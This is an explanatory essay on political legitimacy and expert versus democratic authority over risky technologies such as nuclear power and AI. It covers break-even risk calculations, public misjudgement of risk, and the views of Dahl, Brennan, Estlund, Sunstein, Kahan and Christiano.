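# Who should decide about powerful technologies when experts disagree about the danger

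## What legitimacy, expertise and contested forecasts mean

Some technologies bring large benefits but also carry a risk of catastrophe, and the size of that risk is disputed. Nuclear power, nuclear weapons and genetic engineering have raised this problem, and artificial intelligence (AI) is the main current case. Governments usually consult specialists when deciding what to permit, but specialists' estimates of how probable the gravest dangers are may differ by a factor of ten or more. Somebody still has to decide, because leaving a technology alone is also a decision, and it affects people who had no part in making it. Political philosophers ask who has the right to make such a decision for everyone, while risk analysts ask how probable a harm must be before the benefits of a restriction outweigh its drawbacks.

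Both questions concern oversight, the power to inspect, permit, restrict or stop what the developers of a technology do. A ministry that licenses reactors has oversight, and so does a court that can order a laboratory to close.

### Power and the right to use it

Legitimacy is the right of a person or body to make binding decisions for others, which is different from the power to do so. If only one company has the machines and staff to build a certain system, it decides in practice whether the system will exist, but that power does not by itself give it the right to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) also distinguishes legitimate authority from "effective" authority, which lasts as long as enough people go along with it.

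The word also has a purely descriptive use, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. On his account, a regime is legitimate when the people under it believe that it is. An opinion poll can measure legitimacy in this sense, but it cannot settle whether a regulator has the right to close a laboratory. The Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy's *Legitimacy* extends the standard beyond states to international agencies and municipalities, so one may ask whether a safety agency is legitimate, just as one may ask about a parliament.

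Philosophers disagree about what gives anyone the right to make decisions that bind others. Pure proceduralists hold that a decision binds everyone, including those who think it mistaken, if the process was fair and democratic. They argue that people who disagree deeply share no standard for judging the result, so they can only share a fair way of reaching it. David Estlund objected that tossing a coin is also fair, so fairness alone can't explain why the process should be democratic. Thomas Christiano holds that democracy is fair in a distinctive way, because people publicly treat one another as equals only in a democracy.

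Instrumentalists judge whether an authority is legitimate by its results. Jeremy Bentham held that a law is legitimate if it adds to the happiness of the citizens. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, held that an authority is legitimate when people comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by using their own judgement. For example, someone who wants to stay alive does better to follow a toxicologist's instructions than to guess, which is why expertise can seem to carry a right to command. Estlund and others reply that this confuses authority on what is true with authority over what people must do. John Rawls and Jeremy Waldron objected to Bentham's version because a calculation of total benefit convinces the people who gain by it but gives those who lose no reason to accept it.

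Many philosophers hold mixed views, on which both the procedure and the quality of the outcome count toward legitimacy. The two can conflict when the danger is grave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Ross Mittiga and Fabienne Peter have asked whether an undemocratic decision can be legitimate when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence for what needs doing is robust, and the democratic process is failing to deal with the threat. When experts dispute the forecast, the condition of robust evidence is in doubt. A government that set aside its normal procedures because of one camp's estimate would be assuming the point in dispute.

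### Delegated authority and guardianship

Democracies hand much of their oversight to specialists. In the United States, for example, the Food and Drug Administration decides which medicines companies may sell, under statutes that Congress passed. Few legislators could assess the trial data themselves, and voters don't decide on individual medicines. But Congress can amend the statutes, question the head of the agency in public and cut the agency's budget, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. The agency's authority is delegated, which means that the public or its representatives lend it to experts and can take it back.

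Guardianship is rule by a qualified minority. The political scientist Robert Dahl (1985) traced the idea to Plato and Confucius in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*. He explained that under guardianship the people have given up their authority for good and have no recourse except revolution. Dahl rejected the idea, though he thought nuclear weapons provided about the strongest case for it, since few subjects are so complex and none has such large consequences.

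The two arrangements differ in whether the public can recover the power. On Dahl's account, a public could give experts all of its authority over a technology and still be delegating, provided it could take that authority back. He treated officials' abuse of delegated authority as a serious but separate problem. In practice the distinction can blur, because delegated power may be hard to recover. A legislature may keep the legal right to overrule an agency but have nobody who understands the agency's work, or the experts may make a decision that nobody can undo.

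### The questions inside a decision on risk

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) starts from the premise that people cannot avoid risk and can only choose between risks. Banning a new kind of reactor, for instance, still leaves the risks of whatever power stations run instead. Any such choice involves asking how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and how much risk is acceptable in return for the benefits.

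*Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) describes risk analysis as working out the ways a system could fail, then computing the probability and consequences of those failures. A forecast is usually narrower. For example, "a 5% chance of a severe accident within thirty years" gives a likelihood, but it indicates severity only as far as the forecaster has defined "severe", and it leaves open whether 5% is too much. It is also incomplete until the forecaster specifies what governments will do in the meantime, since a forecast that already assumes strict regulation does not show what would happen without it.

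Dahl borrowed an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which everyone knows all the numbers but the question of what is acceptable remains open. A new influenza will kill 600 people unless the authorities act. One programme would certainly save 200 of them. Another has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 on average, so the choice depends on one's attitude to risk, and Dahl concluded that no single answer is correct. Most people even change their choice when given a different description of the same two programmes, and sophisticated respondents do so as often as naive ones. In real policy, he added, people seldom know the probabilities and can at best guess a vague range for them.

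### False alarms, missed dangers and the break-even probability

Whoever decides can make either of two errors. A false alarm is a warning about a danger that was not real, or a restriction based on such a warning. A missed danger is a real danger that people dismissed or did not respond to.

Weather forecasters count both missed storms and false alarms. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) sets out the simplest case, in which a warning is either issued or not, and the storm either comes or does not. Anyone who acts on a warning pays for protection, and anyone unprotected when the storm strikes suffers a loss. Forecasters who warn more readily catch more storms but also raise more false alarms, and this tradeoff gets worse as the hazard gets rarer. Suppose protection costs a tenth of the loss. For a hazard that strikes on one day in thirty,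 Stephenson's formula implies that following the warnings beats ignoring them, on average, only if a warning is more than about three times as likely on a day with the hazard as on a day without it. For a hazard that strikes on one day in a thousand, the warning must be about 111 times as likely.

Nobody can keep such a tally for catastrophes that have happened rarely or never. If a government stops an experiment that would have ended in disaster, no disaster occurs, and the successful restriction looks the same as a response to a false alarm. The absence of a disaster does not refute the forecast either, because a danger that experts correctly give a 10% chance fails to occur nine times in ten.

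The decision therefore has to rest on how likely people think the harm is beforehand. The break-even probability is the probability of harm above which a restriction is worth its cost. If the harm has probability p and would cause a loss of L, doing nothing costs pL on average. If complete protection costs C, it is worth buying when p is above C/L.

Restrictions on a technology seldom protect completely. Developers may move abroad, or the rules may reach only some of the causes. Let e be the share of the possible loss that the restriction removes. The average costs are then:

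- without the restriction, pL
- with the restriction, C + p(1 − e)L

The restriction pays when C + p(1 − e)L is less than pL. Subtracting p(1 − e)L from both sides leaves C < peL, and so

p > C/(eL)

Suppose a restriction costs $25 billion, which is 2.5% of a possible loss of $1,000 billion, and would halve that loss. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the probability of harm is above 5% (2.5% divided by 0.5). Two honest advisers agree on these figures, but one puts the probability of harm at 2% and the other at 12%. The first expects the restriction to prevent $10 billion in losses and recommends against it. The second expects it to prevent $60 billion and recommends it.

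The size of a disagreement between experts matters less than whether their estimates fall on the same side of the threshold. Advisers who estimate 0.2% and 4% differ by a factor of twenty, but both would leave this technology unrestricted, and advisers who estimate 6% and 60% would both restrict it. When the estimates fall on either side of the threshold, averaging them may not settle the question, because the answer can depend on which average is used. The ordinary average of 2% and 12% is 7%, which favours the restriction, but their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 4.9%, just below the threshold. The threshold also depends on the other quantities. If the restriction removed only a fifth of the loss, the threshold would rise to 12.5%, and both advisers would oppose the restriction.

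### What the formula leaves out

C and L are totals, so they don't show who bears the losses. A firm and its customers may bear most of the cost of a restriction, while strangers bear most of the danger. With a new medicine, the burden of a delay can instead fall on the patients who would have benefited. The objection that Rawls and Waldron made to Bentham applies here too, because a favourable total gives the people who lose no reason to accept the decision. The formula also leaves out consent. It treats a patient who agrees to a dangerous operation the same as a neighbour of a chemical plant who runs the same risk of death without having agreed to it.

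The formula compares restricting now with never restricting, but a government can often lift a restriction when it knows more, and it cannot reverse an extinction. People who value the chance to correct their mistakes therefore have a reason to restrict at a lower probability than the formula gives. The same reasoning can favour allowing the technology if a ban would scatter the researchers and end work that would be hard to restart.

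An average also gives no special weight to the worst outcomes. Stephenson calculated the losses from a month of daily warnings about a hazard such as frost. Average losses were lowest when forecasters raised false alarms on 8% of the days without the hazard, but the most extreme losses were lowest when they did so on 23% of those days. Someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst months therefore has reason to accept nearly three times as many false alarms. It is unclear how far this applies to a single catastrophe, because the calculation adds up losses over many independent days.

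The hardest part of using the formula is estimating p. An insurer can take the probability of a house fire from records, but for a disaster without precedent p is a judgement, and a careful expert may regard 2% and 12% as equally defensible. If the threshold falls within that range, the result depends on how someone chooses to treat the range, for example by using the middle or the worst credible figure. Two people who disagree over a ban can still use the formula to check whether they differ on p, C, e or something it leaves out.

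### Alarmism and complacency

Alarmism is stating a danger more strongly than the evidence available at the time supports, and complacency is stating it more weakly. Later events do not change whether a statement was alarmist or complacent. An adviser who puts the chance of harm at 12%, on evidence that supports 12%, is not an alarmist if nothing goes wrong. An official who declares a plant perfectly safe without checking is complacent, even if the plant runs for forty years without an accident. Careful people can still raise a false alarm or miss a danger that nobody had any sign of yet.

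*Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025), drawing on work by Stephen Cave and colleagues, lists both exaggerated threats and unrealistic optimism as distortions of the public discussion of AI. Because both can occur in the same debate, showing that one party has overstated a danger does not show that its opponents have described it correctly. Where experts dispute what the evidence supports, a charge of alarmism is part of that dispute and cannot settle it.

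### Who decides, and on how much evidence

If one adviser puts the risk from a technology at 2% and another puts it at 12%, a government faces a dispute about the size of the risk and another about who should decide what to do. Some would give the decision to the people who know most. Others hold that it belongs to citizens and their representatives, however technical the subject. A third group would have experts estimate the danger and citizens decide how much of it to accept.

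The other dispute is about how much evidence a restriction needs. Supporters of precaution argue that a grave enough danger can justify a restriction before anyone has proved the danger is real. Their opponents think unproven forecasts are too weak a reason to deny people liberties and benefits they could otherwise have.

Taking a side in one dispute does not commit anyone to a side in the other. A parliament may ban a technology on little evidence, and a panel of scientists may insist on proof. But whoever has the right to decide also chooses which losses to count and how much risk to accept, and when advisers give estimates of 2% and 12%, those choices determine whose advice is followed.

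## The case for giving experts the decision

Some people argue that those who understand a dangerous technology should make the decisions about it, because everyone is safer when they do. In the moderate version of this view, elected governments would delegate more decisions to specialist agencies and shield them from political pressure, but keep the power to overrule them. The strong version is epistocracy, which gives more political power to people with more knowledge. An epistocracy might give well-informed citizens extra votes or let a council of knowledgeable people veto laws.

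Supporters of giving experts the decision claim that experts are more competent to make it, that the public judges risk badly, that politicians face pressure from elections and lobbies, and that these decisions require speed and secrecy.

### The right to a competent decision

The philosopher Jason Brennan argued for epistocracy in *Against Democracy* (2016), starting from the example of a criminal trial. He holds that enforcing a jury's verdict would wrong the defendant if the jurors ignored the evidence, failed to understand it, or convicted him because they disliked people of his race, because people with that much power over someone's life owe him a competent decision made in good faith.

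He then extends the principle to government. States also take away liberty and property by force, and their decisions can ruin people's prospects. An electorate resembles a jury because its choice binds people who voted the other way and children who could not vote. Brennan cites survey evidence that many voters know very little about politics. Voters gain little by studying the issues because a single vote almost never changes the result. He concludes that citizens have a strong claim to live under a system that gives informed people more weight, if that system would make more competent decisions.

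The analogy fits dangerous technologies fairly well. Someone who lives beside a reactor has as much at stake as a defendant, and an incompetent decision to ban a medicine can kill a patient.

Brennan's principle disqualifies incompetent rulers without appointing anyone in their place. He tries to avoid Estlund's objection that knowing better does not make anyone the boss by not claiming that knowledge confers a right to rule. The principle also applies to experts, since a panel that misreads the evidence on a reactor wrongs the neighbours just as a careless electorate would. Brennan therefore makes his argument for epistocracy conditional on how real institutions perform. The argument is less helpful when two competent advisers put the risk at 2% and 12%, because a standard of competence can exclude someone who is guessing, but both advisers would meet it.

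### How the public misjudges risk

Evidence that specialists and lay people rank dangers differently goes back to the 1970s. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies by the risk of death each posed to American society. The raters were 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 students, 25 members of a business club and 15 professional risk assessors. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power first, while the professionals ranked it twentieth. The professionals ranked X-rays seventh, and the League members twenty-second. The professionals' ratings followed the estimated number of annual deaths most closely, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.62 for the students and 0.50 for the League members. The groups were small and not randomly sampled, so the figures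 are only a rough guide to what Americans or experts in general thought.

One explanation is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discussed it in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). For example, people underestimate deaths from heart disease, strokes and asthma, which get little publicity, and greatly overestimate deaths from accidents and electrocution, which get a lot. The habit saves effort and often gives a good enough answer, because common events are usually easy to remember.

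Sunstein described a further error, neglect of probability, in *Laws of Fear* (2005). When an outcome arouses strong feelings, people react to how bad it would be and give little weight to how likely it is. In an experiment he cited, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 if the chance was 1% and $10 if it was 99%. To avoid losing $20, people would pay $1 at a 1% chance and $18 at a 99% chance. Anyone who reacts to a catastrophe as these people reacted to the shock will demand much the same restriction whether its probability is 0.2% or 12%, and so will often support a restriction when the probability is below the break-even point or oppose one when it is above.

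Both errors occur in individual minds, and Kuran and Sunstein argue that they spread through an availability cascade. An accident or a news story draws attention to some danger. People who know little about it take their neighbours' alarm as evidence and become alarmed themselves. Others have doubts but keep quiet, or profess a fear they do not feel, to avoid disapproval. Each new expression of fear makes the danger easier to call to mind, so it seems more likely, and more people speak up. Activists, companies and politicians who understand the process can start it deliberately. The people who join in need not be foolish, since it is often sensible to follow others when you have no information of your own. But the same facts can leave one country frightened and another calm, as with nuclear power in the United States and France.

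Their main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway at Niagara Falls, New York, where a chemical company buried more than 21,000 tons of waste between 1942 and 1953. More than 200 houses later went up around it. The canal overflowed in 1976, and tests found carcinogens in basements, at low levels that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not consider threatening. Newspapers reported the residents' fears, and a local woman, Lois Gibbs, organised petitions and protests. In August 1978 the state health commissioner declared an emergency and asked pregnant women and children under two to leave. The other residents then asked why their own health mattered less. The governor, who was facing a close election, agreed to relocate 239 families. In May 1980 the *New York Times* reported on its front page that a study had found abnormal chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents. The EPA had not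 yet reviewed the study, which scientists later discredited. President Carter then ordered the relocation of another 700 families, and Congress passed the Superfund law on waste sites the same year. By 1994 Congress had spent or committed $13.6 billion on Superfund.

Kuran and Sunstein report that follow-up studies found no abnormal pattern of illness among the residents. They conclude that nobody has proved the waste was a significant risk, which is a weaker claim than that it was harmless. They chose the case for its vividness, and admit in a footnote that they are exploiting their readers' availability heuristic. One striking case can't show how often cascades are false alarms, and they accept that some cascades draw attention to real dangers that had been neglected. Social pressure can also hide a danger. They note that in the 1970s, the few people who thought secondhand smoke was harmful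 risked an angry reply if they asked a smoker to move.

### Insulation from elections and lobbies

Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, proposed an institutional remedy in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). He thought regulators often spent heavily on removing the last traces of one hazard while neglecting larger ones. One of his examples was a lawsuit over a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire. The site was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year without significant harm. Spending another $9.3 million would raise that to 245 days, but the site was a swamp and no children played there. Breyer blamed a circle in which public fear leads Congress to write rigid laws, agencies apply them using uncertain science, and the poor results deepen public distrust.

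Breyer proposed a small, central group of civil servants with experience in several health and environmental agencies, in Congress and in the White House budget office. The group would compare and rank risks across the whole government, and move money from small risks to large ones. He wanted it to have prestige, authority and some protection from politics.

Kuran and Sunstein suggested a similar committee in Congress, which would rank risks and have power over both legislation and spending. Members of Congress need to keep their seats, so they yield quickly to a cascade, and each existing committee sees only the hazards in its own field. Having to rank risks would make members compare hazards across fields. Insulating regulators from public pressure would also free them to deal with serious dangers that the public is ignoring. Kuran and Sunstein cite an estimate that the American government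 could save 60,000 more lives a year for the same money. The estimate goes back to an unpublished doctoral dissertation, and counting lives leaves out any reason people may have for fearing some deaths more than others.

Another reason to insulate these decisions from elections is that preventing a rare disaster costs money now, while the benefit may come decades after the next election and nobody will see it. Politicians get little credit for spending on prevention, but an official with a long fixed term has less to fear from that. An agency that is safe from voters may still fall under the influence of the industry it regulates. Kuran and Sunstein expected lobbies to put heavy pressure on the new committee, but hoped that published rankings would expose special favours and provoke rival lobbies to object.

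In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein proposed giving more regulatory power to experts insulated from politics, who would compare the costs and benefits of each rule in monetary terms. He argued that democratic governments should respond to people's "values, not to their blunders".

### Speed and secrecy

Some decisions cannot wait for a public debate. Ter-Minassian sets out this argument for AI, where development outpaces democratic procedure and urgent decisions may need immediate expert judgement. Ter-Minassian cites the COVID-19 lockdowns as a case where epidemiologists' expertise had to override public opinion. But elected governments ordered most of the lockdowns in democracies, so the example supports listening to experts more than giving them power. A legislature can also prepare for emergencies by authorising an agency to shut down a reactor at once and justify the order afterwards.

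With some technologies, the evidence itself is dangerous to share. By 2011 two research groups had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. Voters could not judge whether the methods were safe to publish without seeing them, which would have meant making them public. The American government instead consulted an expert committee, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which first advised leaving out the details. In March 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts, the board supported publication, in one case by 12 votes to 6. Secrecy had limited who could take part, but the experts still disagreed. Secrecy also doesn't have to exclude politicians, since a legislature can clear some of its own members to see the evidence.

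### Whether public fears are errors

The argument from misjudgement assumes that when the public disagrees with experts, the public is usually mistaken. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) disputed this in *Fear of Democracy*, a review of Sunstein's book. Dan Kahan is a legal scholar, and Slovic had helped to run the 1979 survey. They argued that people form beliefs about risk that fit their picture of a good society, a tendency they called cultural cognition. Someone who admires private enterprise and established authority tends to think industrial pollution is a minor danger, because regulating it would imply that markets and business leaders had failed, while someone who blames commerce for inequality tends to think it is serious. On this account, experts who dismiss a public fear are often overriding a view about how people should live together.

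The 1979 survey offers some support. The League members and students expected nuclear power to kill fewer people in an ordinary year than any other item on the list, but still rated it the most dangerous because they were thinking of a disastrous year. Their fear combined a factual belief about how likely a disaster is, which may be wrong, with a judgement that many deaths at once are worse than the same number spread out. Sunstein himself had allowed for such judgements in *Experts, Economists, Democrats* (1997), which criticised expert approaches for ignoring features of citizens' risk judgements that are "far from irrational".

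Kahan and his co-authors also thought that culture explained disagreements among experts. Kahan and Slovic (2006) repeated in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that worldviews pervade experts' assessments as well as the public's. If that is right, moving a decision from voters to specialists may only replace one set of values with another that is harder to see.

In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) replied that cultural cognition is a product of bounded rationality, the limits on what people know and how well they reason. People pick up beliefs from those around them, and a false belief about how many deaths a chemical causes is still false when a whole community shares it. He wrote that officials should respect citizens' values, but that it is "hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact".

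Kahan spent the next decade testing this reply. If cultural cognition came from hasty thinking, careful thinkers should agree more with the experts and with one another. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), he reported instead that the people most disposed to careful reasoning were the most polarised on climate change, fracking and carrying concealed handguns.

In one experiment, he and his colleagues showed people the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. The rash improved in 223 patients who used the cream and got worse in 75. Among patients who did not use it, 107 improved and 21 got worse. The improvement rate was therefore lower with the cream (75%) than without it (84%), although the larger number of improved patients makes the cream look effective. Fewer than half the participants answered correctly, and those who were good with numbers did better. The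 researchers then presented the same kind of table as evidence on gun control and crime. This time, skill with numbers helped people a great deal when the correct answer suited their politics, but hardly at all when it did not. This should trouble supporters of expert rule too, because experts are good with numbers. However, the participants were members of the public, so the experiment does not show how specialists treat evidence in their own field.

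Sunstein's account still fits many risks. Kahan found that people who understand more science do tend to agree with the experts on questions that have not become political, such as artificial sweeteners or radiation from mobile phones. Kahan and Slovic also conceded that they had overstated their position if they seemed to think democracy must respect every belief grounded in culture, however mistaken.

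Regulators then have to separate citizens' values from the errors mixed up with them. Cost-benefit analysis tries to do this by combining scientific estimates of a danger with the amounts people pay, or say they would pay, to avoid similar dangers. But the electric shock experiment suggests that the same errors distort those amounts, and in 1997 Sunstein himself had called private willingness to pay an inadequate way to evaluate risks.

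In *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, a 2005 post on the law blog Balkinization, Kahan also suggested that the best case for his opponent's programme may be that technical language avoids conflict. If a law on guns or pollution rests on a calculation, neither side can easily treat the law as an official verdict on its way of life. This works only if the losing side accepts the calculation as neutral, which is unlikely when well-known experts publicly dispute its numbers.

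### Delegation or epistocracy

Most of these arguments support only the moderate version. People who misjudge particular risks can still decide sensibly to let an agency rank them, and can take the power back if the agency does badly. Breyer's group would have worked under laws that Congress could change. Kuran and Sunstein wanted to slow hasty responses, not shut out changing social values. The need for speed justifies emergency powers with a later review, and the need for secrecy justifies limiting who sees the evidence. None of this is a reason to take away anyone's vote or count it for less.

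Brennan's argument goes further, because an electorate that is unfit to choose policies may also be unfit to choose the politicians who supervise the agencies. He discusses several remedies, including an exam for voters, extra votes for the better informed (which John Stuart Mill proposed in 1861), and a council that could veto laws but not make them. The need for such remedies depends on how much voters' ignorance affects what governments do. If uninformed voters elect politicians who leave reactor safety to a competent agency, people living near the reactor may already have the competent decision Brennan thinks they deserve.

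Epistocracy might not put technical specialists in charge. An exam in politics and economics would select citizens who know more than average about government but perhaps nothing about reactors or viruses. A veto council of specialists would come closer, but whoever set the qualifications for membership could determine its decisions. When experts' estimates of a danger differ by a factor of ten, a council of people who build the technology could reach the opposite decision from a council of people who study its accidents.

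## The case for keeping the decision democratic

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the closest precedent for the present debate, Robert Dahl asked whether specialists should decide about a technology that could destroy their country. Anyone fit to decide would need sound moral judgement, technical knowledge and virtue, which he defined as the ability and will to seek the public good instead of their own. He argued that nuclear specialists have a special claim only to technical knowledge, and that even this helps less in choosing a policy than it seems to.

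### Why Dahl rejected nuclear guardians

Dahl listed moral questions that any nuclear policy has to answer. May a country threaten a war that it would be wrong to fight, in order to prevent that war? Which targets may it attack? Could surrender ever be better than fighting on? Nothing in a weapons planner's training gives special insight into these questions, and Dahl suspected that the work might even dull a person's moral sense. Technical terms can also obscure moral choices. In a German war game in 1962, strikes aimed only at military targets notionally killed between 10 and 15 million people, although that description suggests civilians would be spared.

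Specialists know more about how the weapons work, but learning one subject thoroughly leaves little time for others, and nuclear policy draws on many. Specialists also rely on assumptions about how the world behaves that no experiment has tested. Dahl's example was the American decision to put several warheads on each missile, aimed at separate targets. The Soviet Union did the same, as critics had predicted from common sense about rivals, and arms control became harder. By the time Dahl wrote, the Pentagon was suggesting that both countries return to single-warhead missiles. The example shows how a policy can fail because of an assumption that engineers are no better placed to check than anyone else, though one mistake picked out with hindsight doesn't prove that critics generally judge better than planners.

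Dahl also cited John Kemeny, the mathematician who led the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Kemeny had met distinguished scientists whose beliefs were almost religious, and who claimed to be certain of things they knew were only slightly possible.

Dahl thought the experts' advantage shrinks further when a choice involves both uncertainty and a tradeoff between values. He imagined two strategies. The first has a good chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but if war comes anyway, nearly every American dies. The second is much less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population. Suppose the chance of war is 10% under the first strategy and 40% under the second. The expected death toll is then about a tenth of the population under either. An expert can calculate this, but the result does not settle whether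 a nation should prefer the smaller risk of being wiped out or the larger risk of losing a quarter of its people, and Dahl concluded that there can be no expert answer.

That conclusion is too strong if experts can narrow the probabilities. If they could show that the second strategy had an 80% chance of war, it would kill twice as many people on average as the first, and few people would choose it. In Dahl's example, the experts can still rule out bad options. They lose their special standing when the choice between the remaining options depends mainly on what people value, or when the experts can't agree on the probabilities.

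On virtue, Dahl pointed to twentieth-century regimes that had claimed to be the true guardians of the common good. Their rulers made terrible mistakes, partly because subordinates distorted the information they passed up. Nobody had found a satisfactory way to choose guardians, train them or remove the bad ones. Democracies also make mistakes, but Dahl held that their people can learn from them. This argument is weakest when a mistake could destroy the country, because its people would have no chance to learn from it.

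Most of those who want experts to decide are asking only for delegated authority. Dahl accepted delegation on the condition that most citizens know enough to understand the terms on which they can safely delegate. If they don't, he wrote in a passage that Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy* quotes, they have given up control over their lives, and the outward forms of democracy cover a "de facto regime of guardianship". By this standard, citizens or their representatives need both the legal right to overrule a safety agency and the ability to tell when they should use it.

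### Dahl's remedy

In *Sketches for a Democratic Utopia*, Dahl (1987) set out a remedy he had first proposed in an earlier book. Citizens would use interactive television to get information on any public issue, at whatever level of difficulty suited them. Commissions of scholars would describe the options, estimate the likely consequences of each and assess how reliable those estimates were. Professional associations and learned societies would appoint the scholars, to keep the government from picking them.

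Dahl proposed a "minipopulus" of about a thousand randomly chosen citizens who would spend a year studying a single issue, with scholars to advise them, and then rank the options. They would have no power to make law, but officials who rejected their ranking would have to explain why. Dahl thought the ranking would represent what the whole public would prefer if it had learned as much as these citizens had.

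Dahl admitted he worried that his commissions might return power to the guardians. The worry is greatest when experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten, because a commission has to decide whether to report one estimate, an average or the full range, and citizens may never hear of an estimate it leaves out. Having several associations appoint the members makes it harder for one camp to control the report. Foreign Policy In Focus called these reforms "so much tweaking" and argued that the world should get rid of nuclear weapons instead of adjusting democracy to them.

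### Why knowing better does not confer authority

Dahl's argument depends on how good experts are. David Estlund tried to show that even a group that did know best would not thereby have a right to rule. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) breaks the opposing argument into three premises: political questions have true answers, a small elite knows them, and those who know them should rule. Many democrats deny one of the first two premises, but Estlund disputes the third.

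Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis. Estlund proposes a version of public justification, the requirement that the state coerce people only for reasons they could reasonably accept. An objection carries no weight if it comes from someone who is crazy or vicious, or who thinks his own race should rule the others, but an objection can count even when it is mistaken. Even if the Pope really did know God's will, that would not justify coercing atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because an atheist can reasonably doubt that the Pope knows it.

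The same reasoning applies to a dispute over a dangerous technology. Even if one group of specialists has estimated the danger correctly, a citizen who doubts that the group knows best is neither crazy nor vicious when equally qualified people publicly reject its estimate. On Estlund's account, the group's expertise therefore can't justify putting it in charge.

In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), Estlund objected to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. He granted that education improves political judgement. But educated people may also differ from everyone else in ways that damage their judgement, such as sharing the biases of one class, and this may cancel the benefit. He called this the demographic objection. It also applies to technical specialists, who may have chosen their careers because of how they already felt about the danger. People who build reactors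 may have been less worried about it from the start than people who study accidents.

Estlund models democratic authority on the jury trial. A jailer must not free a convicted prisoner merely because he disagrees with the verdict. The verdict binds him, even if it is wrong, because trials tend to find the truth by a procedure that everyone can accept. Democratic laws bind people in the same way if democracy does better than chance and better than any other generally acceptable procedure. Estlund concedes that some less acceptable procedure might be more accurate.

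The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better answer to "what makes you boss?" than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that the test of general acceptability comes close to assuming that democracy is right. Mulligan argues that the test would rule out democracy along with everything else. This is a serious problem for Estlund, because if reasonable people may doubt that the experts know best, they may also doubt that elections do better than chance, as some do. Estlund can answer only by showing that doubt about elections is less reasonable than doubt about experts, which would require evidence about how well voters and experts decide.

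Daniel Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* makes a narrower argument that does not rely on acceptability. He argued that an expert's authority is justified only as a correction for a person's own unreliability, so the justification fails if the person would be about as unreliable in adopting a policy of obeying the expert. Someone who can't judge toxicology can usually find a toxicologist, because toxicologists mostly agree on what is poisonous. But when one camp of experts puts a risk at 2% and another puts it at 12%, choosing which camp to obey takes much the same skill as judging the risk.

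A democracy can still be governed by knowledgeable people. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a representative democracy that works well will itself give power to more knowledgeable people, and that Estlund's objections do not apply to it. Voters can elect a capable legislature, which then appoints a capable regulator, without anyone's vote counting more than anyone else's.

### Equal standing

Thomas Christiano's argument for democracy in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) starts from equality. He argues that people see the world from their own position and tend to confuse what is good for them with what is good for everyone, usually without noticing. Each person therefore has reason to fear a system in which somebody else's judgement settles matters that they share. An equal vote gives people some protection against others' biases. It also treats people equally in a way that everyone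 can see, including those who lose the vote and think the result unjust.

In a passage published on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2016), Brennan, the defender of epistocracy, quotes Christiano's view that anyone who puts his own judgement above a democratic law is treating himself "like a god or the others like children". Specialists would be doing this if they imposed their estimate of a danger over the legislature's objection, but not if they argued for it in public, because their listeners could still reject it.

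On Christiano's argument, citizens have a claim to an equal say even if they would decide somewhat worse than experts. It is hard to say how much worse is acceptable, because people who die in an avoidable accident gain little from having had an equal vote on the safety rules. The argument is therefore stronger if ordinary people can judge such matters reasonably well.

### Whether large groups judge well

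The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem in 1785 that seems to show that they can. Suppose voters face a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, such as whether a risk is above the break-even point. Each voter has the same probability p of being right, and each one's errors are independent of the others'. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which has probability

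p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if three people vote independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, their majority is right about 57.5% of the time, slightly better than one voter alone. With 101 voters, the chance that at least 51 are right is about 84%, and with 1,001 voters the majority is right about 99.9% of the time. But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less reliable, and a majority of 101 is right only about 16% of the time.

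A larger group can also make up for its members' lower individual ability. A panel of nine independent experts who are each right 70% of the time reaches the right answer by majority vote about 90% of the time. About 165 independent voters who are each right 55% of the time would do equally well, and more such voters would do better than the panel.

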